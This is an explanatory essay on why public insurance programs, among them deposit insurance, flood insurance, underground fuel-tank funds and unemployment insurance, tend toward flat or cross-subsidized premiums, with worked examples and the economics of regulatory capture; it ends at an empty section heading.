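# Why government insurance programs drift toward flat or cross-subsidized pricing

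## How premiums are set, and what a flat price changes

In government insurance, a public body promises to pay for a particular kind of loss, such as the deposits in a failed bank, a flooded house or the damage from a reactor accident. Some programs charge a premium in advance, some bill after a loss and some charge nothing. Private insurers generally try to charge more where the risk is greater. Public programs often charge low-risk and high-risk customers the same, or legally limit what high-risk customers pay, and low-risk customers or taxpayers make up the difference.

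Economists have criticized flat pricing for decades, mostly arguing that cheap cover for dangerous customers leads to more accidents. But some programs do price by risk. In 1991 Congress ordered the fund that insures US bank deposits to charge riskier banks more. It is therefore unclear how strong the drift toward flat prices is, and what drives or stops it. The answer matters for existing programs and for a proposed public backstop for catastrophic losses from artificial intelligence, under which the government would promise to pay losses above what private insurers or the industry will carry. Its customers would be frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

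### Building a premium

Every premium starts from the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, usually per year. A plant with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion accident has an expected loss of $10 million a year. An insurer that collected exactly $10 million a year would still fail, because it has staff to pay and because the accident may come in the second year, when it has saved only $20 million. The rest of the premium, the loading, covers these costs. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988), which American actuaries use as a reference for regulated rates, includes the costs of settling claims, administration and capital. It also calls for charges for random variation around the estimate and for the chance that the estimate is consistently off.

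For rare and very large losses, the cost of capital is by far the largest part of the premium. Suppose an insurer covers only this one plant and holds $1 billion of its shareholders' money to pay claims. If the shareholders want 5% a year beyond what the invested money earns, in return for the risk of losing it, that adds $50 million a year to an expected loss of $10 million. Car insurers avoid most of this charge because crashes are largely independent of one another, so total claims come close to the forecast. A government can also leave much of it out, since it can tax or borrow after the accident, but taxpayers then bear the risk without being paid for it.

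Risk-based premiums rise and fall with each customer's expected loss. If a second plant has a 3% yearly chance of the same accident, the two plants' risk-based premiums are $10 million and $30 million, ignoring the loading. A flat premium is the same for both, in this case $20 million, so the insurer collects $40 million either way. Under the flat premium, the safer plant's owner pays $10 million more than that plant's expected loss, and the riskier plant's owner pays $10 million less. This transfer within the pool is a cross-subsidy. A subsidy can also come from outside the pool. If the government charged each owner $5 million, both would pay less than their expected loss, and taxpayers would cover the other $30 million in an average year.

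Private insurers do not price every customer individually either. When a customer's record is too thin to support an estimate, the Casualty Actuarial Society tells actuaries to use the experience of a group of similar risks, and it warns that groups can become too small to be informative. The safer of the two plants has a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident and the riskier one has a 74% chance, so ten accident-free years would barely help an insurer tell them apart.

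### What the riskier owner does

People have less incentive to prevent losses when someone else pays for them, which is called moral hazard. Suppose the owner of the riskier plant could cut the chance of an accident from 3% to 1% by spending $8 million a year on safety. The expected loss would fall by $20 million a year, for a net gain to society of $12 million a year.

Under risk-based pricing, spending $8 million on the change cuts the owner's premium from $30 million to $10 million, so the owner makes it. Under a flat premium permanently fixed at $20 million, the change would save the owner nothing.

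The harder case is a flat pool that its managers re-price each year to match the total expected loss. The $20 million saving still reaches the members, but they share it equally, so in a pool of *n* members the owner who paid for the improvement gets back 1/*n* of it.

| Members in the pool | Fall in the owner's own premium | Owner's result after spending $8 million | Gain to all the other members together |
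|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 million | +$2 million | $10 million |
| 5 | $4 million | −$4 million | $16 million |
| 50 | $0.4 million | −$7.6 million | $19.6 million |

So the owner pays for the safety measure in a pool of two but not in a pool of five or fifty. In an equal pool of *n* members, a member pays for a measure only if it saves the pool more than *n* times its cost. In a pool of two, members will still make improvements that return more than double their cost, but in a pool of fifty they will pass up almost all improvements.

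Small pools can also solve the problem by agreement. In the pool of five, the owner is $4 million short, and the other four would gain $4 million each. Any one of them would break even by covering the whole gap, and if the four split it, each would come out $3 million ahead. Four companies can plausibly make that deal, or agree on a safety rule and inspect one another, but forty-nine would find it much harder because each has a reason to let the others pay.

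A deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears, can also provide some of the incentive to reduce risk that a risk-based price would. In the pool of five, the owner would make the improvement if each owner bore more than a quarter of any loss, and in the pool of fifty the share would have to be nearly two fifths. But a quarter of this loss is $250 million, and the threat of paying it has little effect on a company that would go bankrupt first.

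### Why customers leave a private pool and stay in a public one

A private insurer that charged both plants a flat $20 million would soon lose the safer one, because a rival could cover it for $13 million, which is the $10 million expected loss plus $3 million of loading. The first insurer would be left with the riskier plant and would have to raise its price to $30 million. This is adverse selection, the tendency of low-risk customers to leave a pool that overcharges them. Competition therefore pushes private prices toward each customer's risk, even when no regulator requires it.

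A government can stop the process by making membership compulsory, or by using tax money to set the price so low that even the safest customer could not do better elsewhere. For catastrophic risks, it can sustain some cross-subsidy without either tool. With the $50 million capital charge from above, a private rival would ask about $60 million to cover the safer plant, so its owner would stay in a flat public pool at $20 million despite the cross-subsidy. The owner might still prefer no insurance, particularly if the company is worth far less than $1 billion, which is one reason to make membership compulsory.

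Compulsory insurance solves adverse selection, because the safer plant's owner can no longer leave, but it doesn't reduce moral hazard. The riskier plant's owner still has no reason to spend the $8 million.

The US Congressional Budget Office's 2022 report *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets* gives two reasons why a government that can sustain a flat price would choose one. Governments want cover to be affordable, and they may lack the data to set prices by risk. The agency adds that even a program meant to pay its way may charge the average cost or use only broad categories of risk, so low-risk customers may end up subsidizing high-risk ones.

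If customers cannot change their risk, a flat price causes no extra accidents and only transfers money between them. In practice, the number of extra accidents depends on how much customers respond to the premium, which the arithmetic does not show.

### A test with leaking fuel tanks

A change in Michigan law let economists measure the response. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules requiring owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them at gas stations, to show that they could pay for a leak. They could buy private insurance of at least $1 million per accident or join a state fund with comparable cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds in 1988 and 1989. State funds of this kind typically charged about $100 per tank per year, whatever the tank's age, construction or history of leaks, and drew most of their money from a fuel tax of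 about one cent a gallon. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003. A common problem in insurance research is that risky customers may choose the more generous insurer, so researchers cannot tell selection from carelessness. The study avoids this problem because the state fund was so cheap that practically every owner joined where one existed, and nobody in Michigan could join after 1995.

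One large private insurer's 2004 rates ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and a past leak added 10% to 20%. A station that replaced three 25-year-old single-walled tanks would cut its yearly premium by about $3,300. Yin and colleagues put the cost of replacing them one year early at roughly $2,700. A station in a state fund would face the same cost but save nothing on its premium.

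The table gives their counts of reported leaks per 100 facilities per year, taken over all facilities, including those that had closed.

| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 60.6% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46.2% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49.0% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules forced owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this difference amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years, saving about $400 million at $125,000 per cleanup. About half of the difference came from Michigan stations that stayed open. They cut their number of tanks by 16%, while stations in the other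 two states hardly changed theirs. The other half came from the closure of leak-prone stations. Stations closed at about the same overall rate in Michigan and Illinois, but more of those that closed in Michigan were leak-prone.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so its leak rate had further to fall. If Michigan's rate had dropped by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5 leaks per 100 facilities instead of 2.56. By that estimate, the reform prevented closer to 2,000 leaks than 3,200, which is still a large number. Advisers in Michigan had also expected the state's cleanup problem to get worse than its neighbors', which is evidence against the idea that leaks would have fallen there without the reform.

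The data also lack installation dates for 14% of the tanks in Michigan, 53% in Illinois and 64% in Indiana, which weakens the comparisons among active stations more than the totals in the table. Nobody recorded what owners spent on prevention, so the researchers inferred it from the number and ages of tanks. Owners with private insurance might also have left leaks unreported to avoid a higher premium. Yin and colleagues doubt this because owners faced fines of $11,000 a day for not reporting leaks and inspectors test the soil whenever a tank is removed.

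I would add that the whole comparison rests on one state's change of policy.

The standard errors account for misrecorded leaks but not for the chance that Michigan diverged from its neighbors for reasons unrelated to the reform. The reform also changed several things at once. It replaced a flat price with a risk-based one, raised a very low price to a much higher one, and moved owners from a public fund to insurers who steered them toward approved maintenance firms. Yin and colleagues asked for replication in the nine states that closed their funds to new claims after Michigan did.

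Safety rules might have served the same purpose as the premium, since the state funds nominally required owners to meet federal technical standards. An EPA official told the researchers that states did not necessarily use their authority to limit payment for non-compliance. Owners and legislators had come to see cleanup money as an entitlement, and refusing to pay left the pollution in the ground.

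Michigan has since gone back to a public fund. The Michigan Legislature's *Underground Storage Tanks* (2015) describes a law that took effect in December 2014 and created a new cleanup fund, financed by a fee of seven eighths of a cent per gallon of fuel. At first, owners bore $50,000 of each claim, or $15,000 if they had fewer than eight tanks and paid $500 a year for each. According to the *FAQ* from Michigan EGLE, the state's environment department, owners now pay no annual premium or fee, and the deductible is $2,000 for owners of up to seven tanks and $10,000 for the rest. For a $125,000 cleanup, the cost Yin and colleagues used, the owner's share has dropped from as much as 40% to at most 8%. The deductible does not depend on a tank's age or construction. Most states have cleanup funds; EPA (2024) counted 35, and these funds pay for most cleanups.

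### The programs

The same choice between flat and risk-based prices has come up in much larger programs:

- Federal deposit insurance repays the depositors of failed US banks out of a fund that the banks themselves pay into.
- The National Flood Insurance Program covers American homes against floods and, as the Congressional Budget Office notes, has historically run a deficit because its premiums were too low.
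- State-created insurers of last resort, such as Citizens in Florida and the FAIR Plan in California, cover homes that private companies refuse.
- Federal crop insurance shares premiums, gains and losses on farmers' policies between the government and private insurers.
- The federal terrorism insurance program charges insurers nothing in advance and must recover most of what it pays out through a later charge on commercial policyholders.
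- The Price-Anderson pool makes the operators of large American power reactors share the cost of a severe accident at any one of them.
- The US government promises launch companies, without a premium, to seek money from Congress for damage to the public above the insurance they must buy, up to a ceiling.
- Export credit agencies insure exporters and their banks against foreign buyers who fail to pay, under minimum premiums that governments have negotiated at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

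## Organized beneficiaries and scattered payers

A flat premium moves money to riskier customers from safer ones or from taxpayers. One political explanation for flat pricing is that those who gain from it may work harder to get it than those who pay for it work to stop it. Economists and political scientists first made this argument about regulated prices such as rail fares and electricity rates, but it applies to insurance with little change.

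### The stakes on each side

Suppose a law moves $100 million a year from 10 million payers to 100 firms. Each payer loses $10 and each firm gains $1 million. Learning about the bill and how their representative voted would take a payer more than $10 worth of time, so hardly anyone will do it. If each firm gives $50,000 to a joint campaign, the campaign has $5 million to spend, and if it succeeds, each firm gets back twenty times its contribution in the first year. The payers could match that sum with fifty cents each, but collecting the money would cost more than it raised.

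The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups organize more easily than large ones. A law that helps a group helps all its members, including those who did nothing to obtain it, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. A firm that would gain $1 million from a law would still come out ahead by spending $50,000 on its own if that raised the law's chances by more than five percentage points. A payer who would lose $10 and spent $10 on opposing the law would break even only if that $10 alone defeated a law that was otherwise certain to pass. Members of small groups can also see who is shirking. Large groups usually organize only if they can force people to join or offer them something else, such as cheap travel or a magazine.

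George Stigler, a Chicago economist, applied similar reasoning to regulation in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), arguing that industries generally seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Later writers call this regulatory capture, although Coglianese, a legal scholar, notes that Stigler's article never uses the phrase. "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation" (1976), by Stigler's former student Sam Peltzman, summarizes the theory as an auction in which politicians accept votes and campaign money from the highest bidder in return for the right to tax everyone else. The winner is usually a small group, because the cost of organizing rises faster than the size of the group.

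The auction model fits insurance best when the public pays. Michigan's fuel-tank fund, for example, taxed drivers to pay for gas station owners' cleanups. The model fits less well when safer policyholders subsidize riskier ones, because the safer group may be just as small and well organized.

### How much a politician gives away

In Stigler's auction one group wins everything. Peltzman asked how large a transfer a politician would choose, and found that even the winning group gets less than it could. In his model, the politician tries to maximize a majority

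*M* = *n* × *f* − (*N* − *n*) × *h*

where *N* is the number of voters and *n* the number who benefit. The probability that a beneficiary supports the politician is *f*, and the probability that a payer opposes the politician is *h*. Support rises with the gain per beneficiary, but each extra dollar adds less of it. Opposition rises with the tax per payer, and each extra dollar adds more. The politician therefore increases the transfer until the last dollar loses as many votes as it wins.

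The beneficiaries would like the tax that raises the most money. A slightly lower tax raises almost as much, because payers buy more of the taxed product, and it reduces some of the opposition. The politician therefore always sets the tax below the level the beneficiaries want.

The two plants from the previous section have expected losses of $10 million and $30 million a year. Suppose that shifting $1 million in premiums from the riskier owner to the safer one gains a politician 10 units of support from the riskier owner and loses 1 from the safer. The next million gains 9 and loses 2, and so on. The fifth million gains 6 and loses 5, but the sixth would gain 5 and lose 6, so the politician stops at $5 million. The safer owner then pays $15 million and the riskier one $25 million. These units are invented, but falling gains and rising losses generally produce a partial cross-subsidy, unless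 one side has almost no political weight.

Peltzman reached the same result for regulated prices in general. If one of two customer groups becomes more expensive to serve, a regulator who needs support from both raises both groups' prices, but raises the expensive group's price more. High-cost customers therefore pay more than low-cost ones, but the price difference is smaller than the cost difference. One of his examples is car insurance, where regulators tend to set similar rates for city and country drivers, which benefits city drivers. In insurance, the main cost of serving a customer is the expected loss, so the model implies that premiums rise more slowly with risk than expected losses do.

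Peltzman tested the idea on American air fares, which a federal board then controlled. Long flights cost airlines less per mile than short ones. He used another economist's cost estimates for 29 routes in 1968 and found that long-distance passengers received only about a third of that saving. The board spread the rest over all fares.

Averaged prices also attract rivals who want only the customers who cost less to serve. Peltzman concluded that a regulator who averages prices needs to keep such rivals out. This gives politicians a reason other than protecting victims to make insurance compulsory.

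### Taxes outside the budget

Richard Posner, a lawyer and economist, offered another reason in "Taxation by Regulation" (1971). He argued that legislatures use regulated prices in place of taxes and public spending. A regulator can make a railway keep a loss-making rural line and let it recover the money through higher fares elsewhere. The higher fares are in effect a tax on the other passengers, but they appear in no budget. To help the riskier plant openly, a government would have to find $5 million a year and defend it against other uses. It can give the same help through the premium without an appropriation.

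In Posner's account, the beneficiaries don't need to be organized, because legislators may simply want the service to exist. This makes it easier to explain subsidies for scattered groups such as rural passengers, who should get nothing under Stigler's auction.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted these cases by who pays and who gains in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980).

| | A few pay | Many pay |
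|---|---|---|
| **A few gain** | Interest-group politics: two organized sides bargain | Client politics: the beneficiaries usually win quietly |
| **Many gain** | Entrepreneurial politics: the measure needs someone to rouse the public | Majoritarian politics: general opinion decides |

The Michigan fund is a clear case of client politics. By contrast, when a flat premium makes a few large banks cover the losses of many small ones, the payers can fight back.

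### Governments that do not sort

Premiums could also be flat without any lobbying. Priest (2003), in *Government insurance versus market insurance*, argues that public insurers fail to separate high risks from low ones for institutional reasons. The incentives described in the previous section support this view, because a public insurer with compulsory membership keeps its safe customers even at a flat price. Its officials have to defend every distinction they draw to legislators and affected customers, and they earn nothing extra for drawing it well. Leonard and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Public Insurance Provision and Non-Market Failures*, had earlier argued that public insurance has its own inherent defects, so a flaw in the private market does not show that a public program would do better.

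The two accounts imply different prices. In Peltzman's model, a politician who weighs votes would set exactly equal rates only by coincidence. Exactly equal rates are easier to explain if governments find it hard to sort people. But if they can't sort people at all, it is hard to explain why some programs base each customer's rate on its record.

### Fifty years of deposit insurance bills

The campaign for deposit insurance in the United States is a good test because the likely winners and losers were easy to identify. Most American banks in the early twentieth century had a single office, often because state law prohibited branches. A failed local harvest could cause such a bank to fail, whereas banks with branches could spread their lending over a wider area.

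Calomiris and White (1994), in *The Origins of Federal Deposit Insurance*, collected all 150 bills for federal deposit insurance that members of Congress introduced between 1886 and 1933. Every bill would have charged all banks the same premiums for the same protection, so states with fragile banks stood to gain at the expense of the rest. Only three bills made it out of committee. Calomiris and White suggest that members kept introducing hopeless bills to show constituents that they had tried. They therefore treat authorship of a bill as a sign of what interests in the member's state wanted, and compare the states whose members wrote bills with the others.

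The table gives medians for state-chartered banks and for farm population. The first column covers the states with authors between 1920 and February 1931.

| | States with authors | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Banks failing per year, 1921–29 | 4.67% | 1.07% |
| Estimated yearly loss rate on deposits, 1920s | 2.19% | 0.04% |
| Farm share of population, 1920 | 46% | 31% |

The 34 bills introduced between 1921 and 1931 came from legislators in only nine states, and 14 of them came from Oklahoma and Nebraska. The comparison therefore rests on few cases. Farm states also differed from the others in many ways besides their banks.

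The states that changed sides are better evidence. Members of Congress from Ohio, New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey wrote many of the early bills, but they stopped during the 1900s, as banks in their states opened branches. Branching banks in these states had 56 offices in 1900 and 1,534 in 1930. Once the banks were more stable, a national pool would have cost these states money.

A roll-call vote in December 1913 is less convincing evidence. The Senate passed a deposit insurance amendment by 54 votes to 34, almost entirely on party lines, and the House rejected it by 295 to 59. Calomiris and White find that the 13 states with the most House support had more fragile banks than the others, judged by medians. But the mean failure rate for state-chartered banks was lower in the supportive states, at 0.13% a year, than in the rest, at 0.19%.

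State governments had already tried insuring banks, and the size of the pool seems to have mattered. Before the Civil War, Indiana, Ohio and Iowa each ran a scheme with about thirty banks, which had broad powers and strong incentives to police one another. These schemes suffered almost no losses. Schemes in New York, Vermont and Michigan, with many members and limited liability for each other's debts, were insolvent by the 1840s. Eight more states set up funds between 1907 and 1917, modeled on the failed ones, and all eight collapsed in the 1920s. Calomiris and White argue that mutual policing would not have worked among hundreds of banks, because a bank that monitored another would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with all the rest. Members of Congress from those eight states wrote 55 of the 95 federal bills introduced between 1907 and 1931, so states whose own funds failed were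 among the keenest to share the risk nationally.

### Why the bill passed in 1933

The interest-group account explains events well up to this point. Small banks wanted a cross-subsidy, and larger or more stable banks were organized enough to block it. But by 1933 small banks were weaker than ever, after a decade of failures, and on Stigler's reasoning their chances should have fallen. Congress nevertheless passed deposit insurance almost unanimously, even though President Roosevelt, his Treasury secretary and the American Bankers Association all opposed it. The association's president complained that it would transfer money from big banks to small state-chartered ones, and the large city banks objected that premiums did not depend on risk.

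Calomiris and White attribute this to a change in who was following the issue. Bank failures had cost people savings across the country, and Senate hearings led many voters to blame the big city banks. Henry Steagall, an Alabama congressman who had been writing deposit insurance bills since 1925, became chairman of the House banking committee and refused to let any banking reform through without deposit insurance. His main opponent, Senator Carter Glass, wanted a law separating commercial from investment banking and eventually accepted insurance in exchange. Steagall answered the objection about careless banks partly by limiting coverage. The first limit, $2,500 per depositor, fully protected 97% of depositors but covered only 24% of deposits.

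In Wilson's terms, the issue moved from interest-group politics to entrepreneurial politics. The gains went to millions of small depositors as well as to small banks, and Steagall supplied the organization that the depositors lacked. He also fought to admit banks outside the Federal Reserve, because many small banks had opposed earlier versions of the bill that required them to join. They disliked the central bank's rules more than they valued the subsidy.

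The permanent law of 1935 charged every insured bank one twelfth of 1% of its deposits a year but insured only the first $5,000 per depositor. Large banks therefore paid premiums on uninsured deposits, and they also covered part of weaker banks' losses. After public attention faded, bargaining among the banks resumed. A 1950 law raised the coverage limit, as small banks wanted, and refunded part of the premiums, which pleased large banks.

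Demirgüç-Kunt, Kane and Laeven (2008), in *Determinants of deposit-insurance adoption and design*, used data on 180 countries from 1960 to 2003. They found that private interests, public interests and outside pressure to copy richer countries all helped to explain when countries adopted deposit insurance and how strictly they designed it. Countries where different economic groups shared political power tended to choose designs that let banks shift risk onto the insurer. These are correlations across very different countries, so they can't show who lobbied for what. But Stigler's and Peltzman's models leave out pressure from abroad, which could spread a flat premium to countries where no domestic group had asked for one.

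### Charging employers for layoffs

Most countries finance unemployment insurance with a payroll tax that ignores an employer's layoffs. American states charge by risk instead, varying the tax with each employer's layoff record, which is called experience rating. Federal law encourages this by giving employers a larger credit against a federal tax if their state uses experience rating.

However, the price has a ceiling. A state that keeps to the federal minimums taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, at a top rate of 5.4%, so an employer owes at most $378 per worker. Suppose a builder with 100 workers lays off 30 every winter, and each of the 30 draws $4,000 in benefits. The builder costs the fund $120,000 a year but pays only $37,800 in tax, even at the top rate. Other employers pay the remaining $82,200, and laying off one more worker adds nothing to the builder's tax.

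Anderson and Meyer (1993), in *Unemployment Insurance in the United States*, found that most firms pay considerably less than the full cost of the benefits their layoffs cause. Construction, manufacturing and mining consistently received subsidies from other industries. Firms with more layoffs pay more, but not enough to cover the cost of those benefits, which is the partial cross-subsidy in Peltzman's model.

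Insurance can explain some of this cross-subsidy. An employer who repaid every dollar of benefits would have no insurance, and might go bankrupt if repayment came due during a recession. But insurance against bad luck should favor different industries at different times. If the same three industries gain consistently, the others are paying for a predictable cost.

It is less clear that lobbying produced the transfer, because any ceiling helps the industries that lay off the most people, whatever its authors intended. Part of the subsidy also grew without anyone deciding to increase it. Congress last raised the federal wage base, to $7,000, in 1983, and inflation has since reduced its real value by about 70%. Some states have raised their own bases far above that, but in the others the ceiling has fallen in real terms every year. Organized beneficiaries have an easier task in such a program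 because they only need to prevent a vote on raising the base.

### Prices that moved back toward cost

A few programs have moved toward cost-based pricing, and interest-group theories explain these changes least well. By 1974 the board that set American air fares had adopted cost-based fares. Between 1968 and 1975, fares on the longest routes Peltzman examined rose by less than 30%, while fares on the shortest more than doubled. He wrote that he would not pretend his model offered any insight into the change. Rising costs on short routes could have justified a larger gap in fares, but a regulator in his model would still have spread part of the cost increase over other passengers.

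Congress made a similar change in 1991, when it ordered risk-based premiums for deposit insurance even though small banks had defended their interests well for decades. Peltzman's model can fit such a reversal if each group's political weight has shifted. But he deliberately left open where those weights come from, and without a separate measure of them, the model can be made to fit almost any price.

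Washington State charged all employers the same unemployment tax rate until 1985, when it switched to experience rating because a change in federal law had made the flat rate expensive. Anderson and Meyer found that after the switch, claims fell and the state denied more of them. Employers responded to the new rates, but some of the savings probably came from contesting workers' claims.

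## Legislators and homeowners: capped property premiums

American legislators have held down many homeowners' flood premiums since 1968, and several states do the same for storm insurance. Interest-group theory, however, suggests homeowners should rarely win a subsidy, because they are too numerous and scattered to organize easily.

Legislators cap premiums partly because homeowners notice increases in their bills, often through a higher monthly mortgage payment, and can call the representative who voted for them. When premiums are too low, the shortfall comes due only after a hurricane, and the taxpayers or future policyholders who pay it are unlikely to trace it to a vote years earlier.

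Homeowners also have organized allies. Many mortgages in flood-prone areas require flood insurance, so high premiums can stop a sale. That gives real estate agents, builders and mortgage lenders a reason to lobby on the homeowners' side.

### Cheap flood cover for older homes

Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, after private insurers found they could not sell flood coverage at a profit. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs it. Private companies sell and service most of the policies but bear none of the risk.

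Many people built homes before anyone had mapped the local flood risk. Kunreuther and Pauly, of the Wharton School, explain that high premiums would have cut the value of these homes, which seemed unfair to their owners. The law therefore gave existing homes in high-risk areas a subsidized rate. FEMA later let owners keep their old rate when a new map put their homes in a higher-risk zone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, other policyholders paid for this second discount.

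Even the unsubsidized rates were crude. The Government Accountability Office's *Flood Insurance* (2023) explains that FEMA set them mainly by flood zone and by the building's height above the expected flood level, and applied the same rates nationwide. Coverage of $250,000 cost the same for a $250,000 house as for a $5 million one. But a flood has to destroy the cheaper house to cause $250,000 of damage, while a much smaller and more common flood could do that much damage to the expensive one. FEMA therefore tended to overcharge owners of modest homes and undercharge owners of expensive ones.

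For almost forty years the National Flood Insurance Program borrowed only small sums from the Treasury and repaid them. After Hurricane Katrina and other storms in 2005, it borrowed $16.6 billion in the 2006 fiscal year. It borrowed again after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Hurricane Harvey in 2017. GAO blames the debt largely on the discounted premiums, which kept FEMA from saving money in quiet years. The discounts are only part of the explanation, because Congress never meant the program to save enough for the most extreme floods and gave it the right to borrow for them, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026) points out.

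In October 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the federal flood insurance program's debt. This cost taxpayers roughly $125 per American household, but no household received a bill. The program still owes $22.5 billion, which by law only current and future policyholders repay. They pay about $619 million a year in interest, or nearly $140 per policy. A family that buys its first flood policy today therefore helps pay for floods that happened before it was a customer.

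### The 2012 act and its reversal

Congress tried to end the subsidies with the Biggert-Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act of 2012. The act raised premiums by 25% a year for subsidized second homes, businesses and repeatedly flooded houses until they reached the full rate. Owners of other older homes could keep their subsidy, but lost it immediately if they sold the house or let the policy lapse. The act also required FEMA to phase out the rates that owners had kept from older flood maps.

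FEMA began to apply these rules in 2013, while it was also issuing new flood maps in several coastal areas. Some owners learned that a buyer of their house would owe thousands of dollars a year for flood insurance, and newspapers reported quotes above $20,000. This hurt even owners whose own premiums had not yet risen. At an interest rate of 5%, paying an extra $5,000 a year forever is equivalent to paying $100,000 today, so a careful buyer would offer up to $100,000 less for the house.

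Waters herself called for a delay. In March 2014 Congress passed the Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act, by 306 votes to 91 in the House and 72 to 22 in the Senate. It restored the subsidized rate for buyers, ordered refunds, and limited the yearly increase on most individual policies to 18%. Premiums for second homes, businesses and repeatedly flooded houses continued to rise 25% a year. To recover some of the lost revenue, the act added a yearly surcharge of $25 for a main home and $250 for any other property. The surcharge does not vary with risk, so an owner who already pays the full rate contributes as much as a subsidized neighbor.

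The timing of the two votes explains much of the reversal. In 2012 members of Congress voted for premium increases that no constituent had yet seen, but by early 2014 constituents had received the higher bills and quotes.

### Pricing each house separately

FEMA replaced the old rates with a method called Risk Rating 2.0, which has applied to new customers since October 2021 and to existing customers from their renewal between April 2022 and March 2023. The method calculates each building's premium from features such as its elevation, its distance from water and the cost of rebuilding it. FEMA estimates yearly losses with catastrophe models, which are computer simulations of many possible floods, and now counts floods caused by heavy rain as well as those from rivers and the sea.

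FEMA believed that about 22% of its policies were priced below their full risk when it used the old method, compared with 66% when it used the new one. GAO put the median annual bill, with fees, at $689 in December 2022 and the median full-risk bill at $1,288. A third of policyholders already paid the full rate, and 9% paid less than a quarter of it. About 19% got an immediate cut, and FEMA says many of them own houses that are cheaper to rebuild. Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas have 61% of the program's policies, and all five are among the ten states with the largest increases.

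The 2014 cap still limits increases in premiums below the full rate to 18% a year for most homes. GAO gives the example of a policy that cost $500 in 2022 but should have cost $1,000.

| Year | Full-risk premium | Premium paid | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 2023 | $1,084 | $590 | $494 |
| 2024 | $1,139 | $696 | $443 |
| 2025 | $1,177 | $822 | $355 |
| 2026 | $1,206 | $969 | $237 |
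| 2027 | $1,235 | $1,144 | $91 |
| 2028 | $1,264 | $1,264 | $0 |

At 18% a year, a premium doubles in a little over four years. This policy needs six increases because inflation and growing flood risk push up the full rate by about 4% a year in the meantime. The program collects about $2,100 less than the full price along the way. The number of increases a policy needs is

*n* = ln(*F*/*P*) ÷ ln((1 + *c*)/(1 + *g*)), rounded up,

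where *F* is the full premium, *P* the premium paid now, *c* the cap and *g* the yearly growth of the full premium. With *g* at 4%, a policy that starts at a quarter of its full rate needs eleven increases. The cap thus gives the largest discounts, for the longest time, to the owners who were furthest below their risk.

The cap also ties the premium to what the owner paid last year, so neighbors with identical houses can pay different amounts. A new customer in 2022 with a house like the one in the table paid $1,000, while a long-standing customer next door paid $500.

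For the whole program, GAO estimated a shortfall of $2.7 billion in 2023 and $26.7 billion in total, and projected that 95% of policies would reach their full rate by 2037. Both sums exclude the roughly 30% of each premium that goes to the companies selling the policies, and both assume that everyone renews. If Congress lowered the cap to 9%, as some bills have proposed, reaching 95% would take 34 years instead of 15, and the total shortfall would grow to $69 billion. With a 25% cap, it would take 11 years and the shortfall would be $18 billion.

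### Why Risk Rating 2.0 survived

FEMA introduced the new method under its existing power to set rates, so no member of Congress had to vote for it, and opponents needed a new law to stop it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because opponents of the 2012 act also needed a new law and got one within two years.

The size of the first bill probably mattered more. Under the 2012 act, the premium on a house could rise from a subsidized rate to the full rate on the day the house was sold. Under Risk Rating 2.0, another of GAO's example policies rose from $1,017 to $1,200 in its first year, with a full rate of $2,200. FEMA could already raise most premiums by up to 18% a year under the old method, and had raised them by an average of 6% to 11% a year from 2015 to 2021. Few existing customers therefore had a sudden increase to publicize. FEMA also lets a seller transfer the policy to the buyer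 with its discount, which protects house prices.

Only new customers had to pay the full rate at once, and they had no earlier bill to compare it with. Under the old rules no premium ever fell, so the 19% whose premiums the new method cut would lose if Congress brought the old rates back. The cap that made this reform tolerable came from the 2014 act, which had undone the earlier reform.

Ten states sued FEMA in June 2023, arguing among other things that the new rates conflict with the program's aim of offering insurance at reasonable prices. Magnolia Tribune's *Mississippi Senators want FEMA to halt implementation of Biden-era NFIP Risk Rating* (2026) describes a letter in which a group of senators asked FEMA to stop applying the method, citing a FEMA estimate that 77% of policyholders pay more than they would have under the old system. According to CBS News' *As risk rises, costly coverage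 causes thousands of Texans drop flood insurance*, several senators back a return to the old rates. But a council that President Trump set up to review FEMA concluded in May 2026 that the agency should keep the method and improve it.

Congress has not settled the question. Hemenway (2026), in *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*, counts 36 short-term extensions of the program since the end of the 2017 fiscal year. The latest runs only through December 11, according to the National Association of Home Builders' notice *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026). The program lapsed for six weeks during the government shutdown of late 2025 and could not sell or renew policies. Short extensions mostly carry existing law forward, which keeps in place both FEMA's new pricing method and the cap that slows its phase-in.

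### Florida's insurer of last resort

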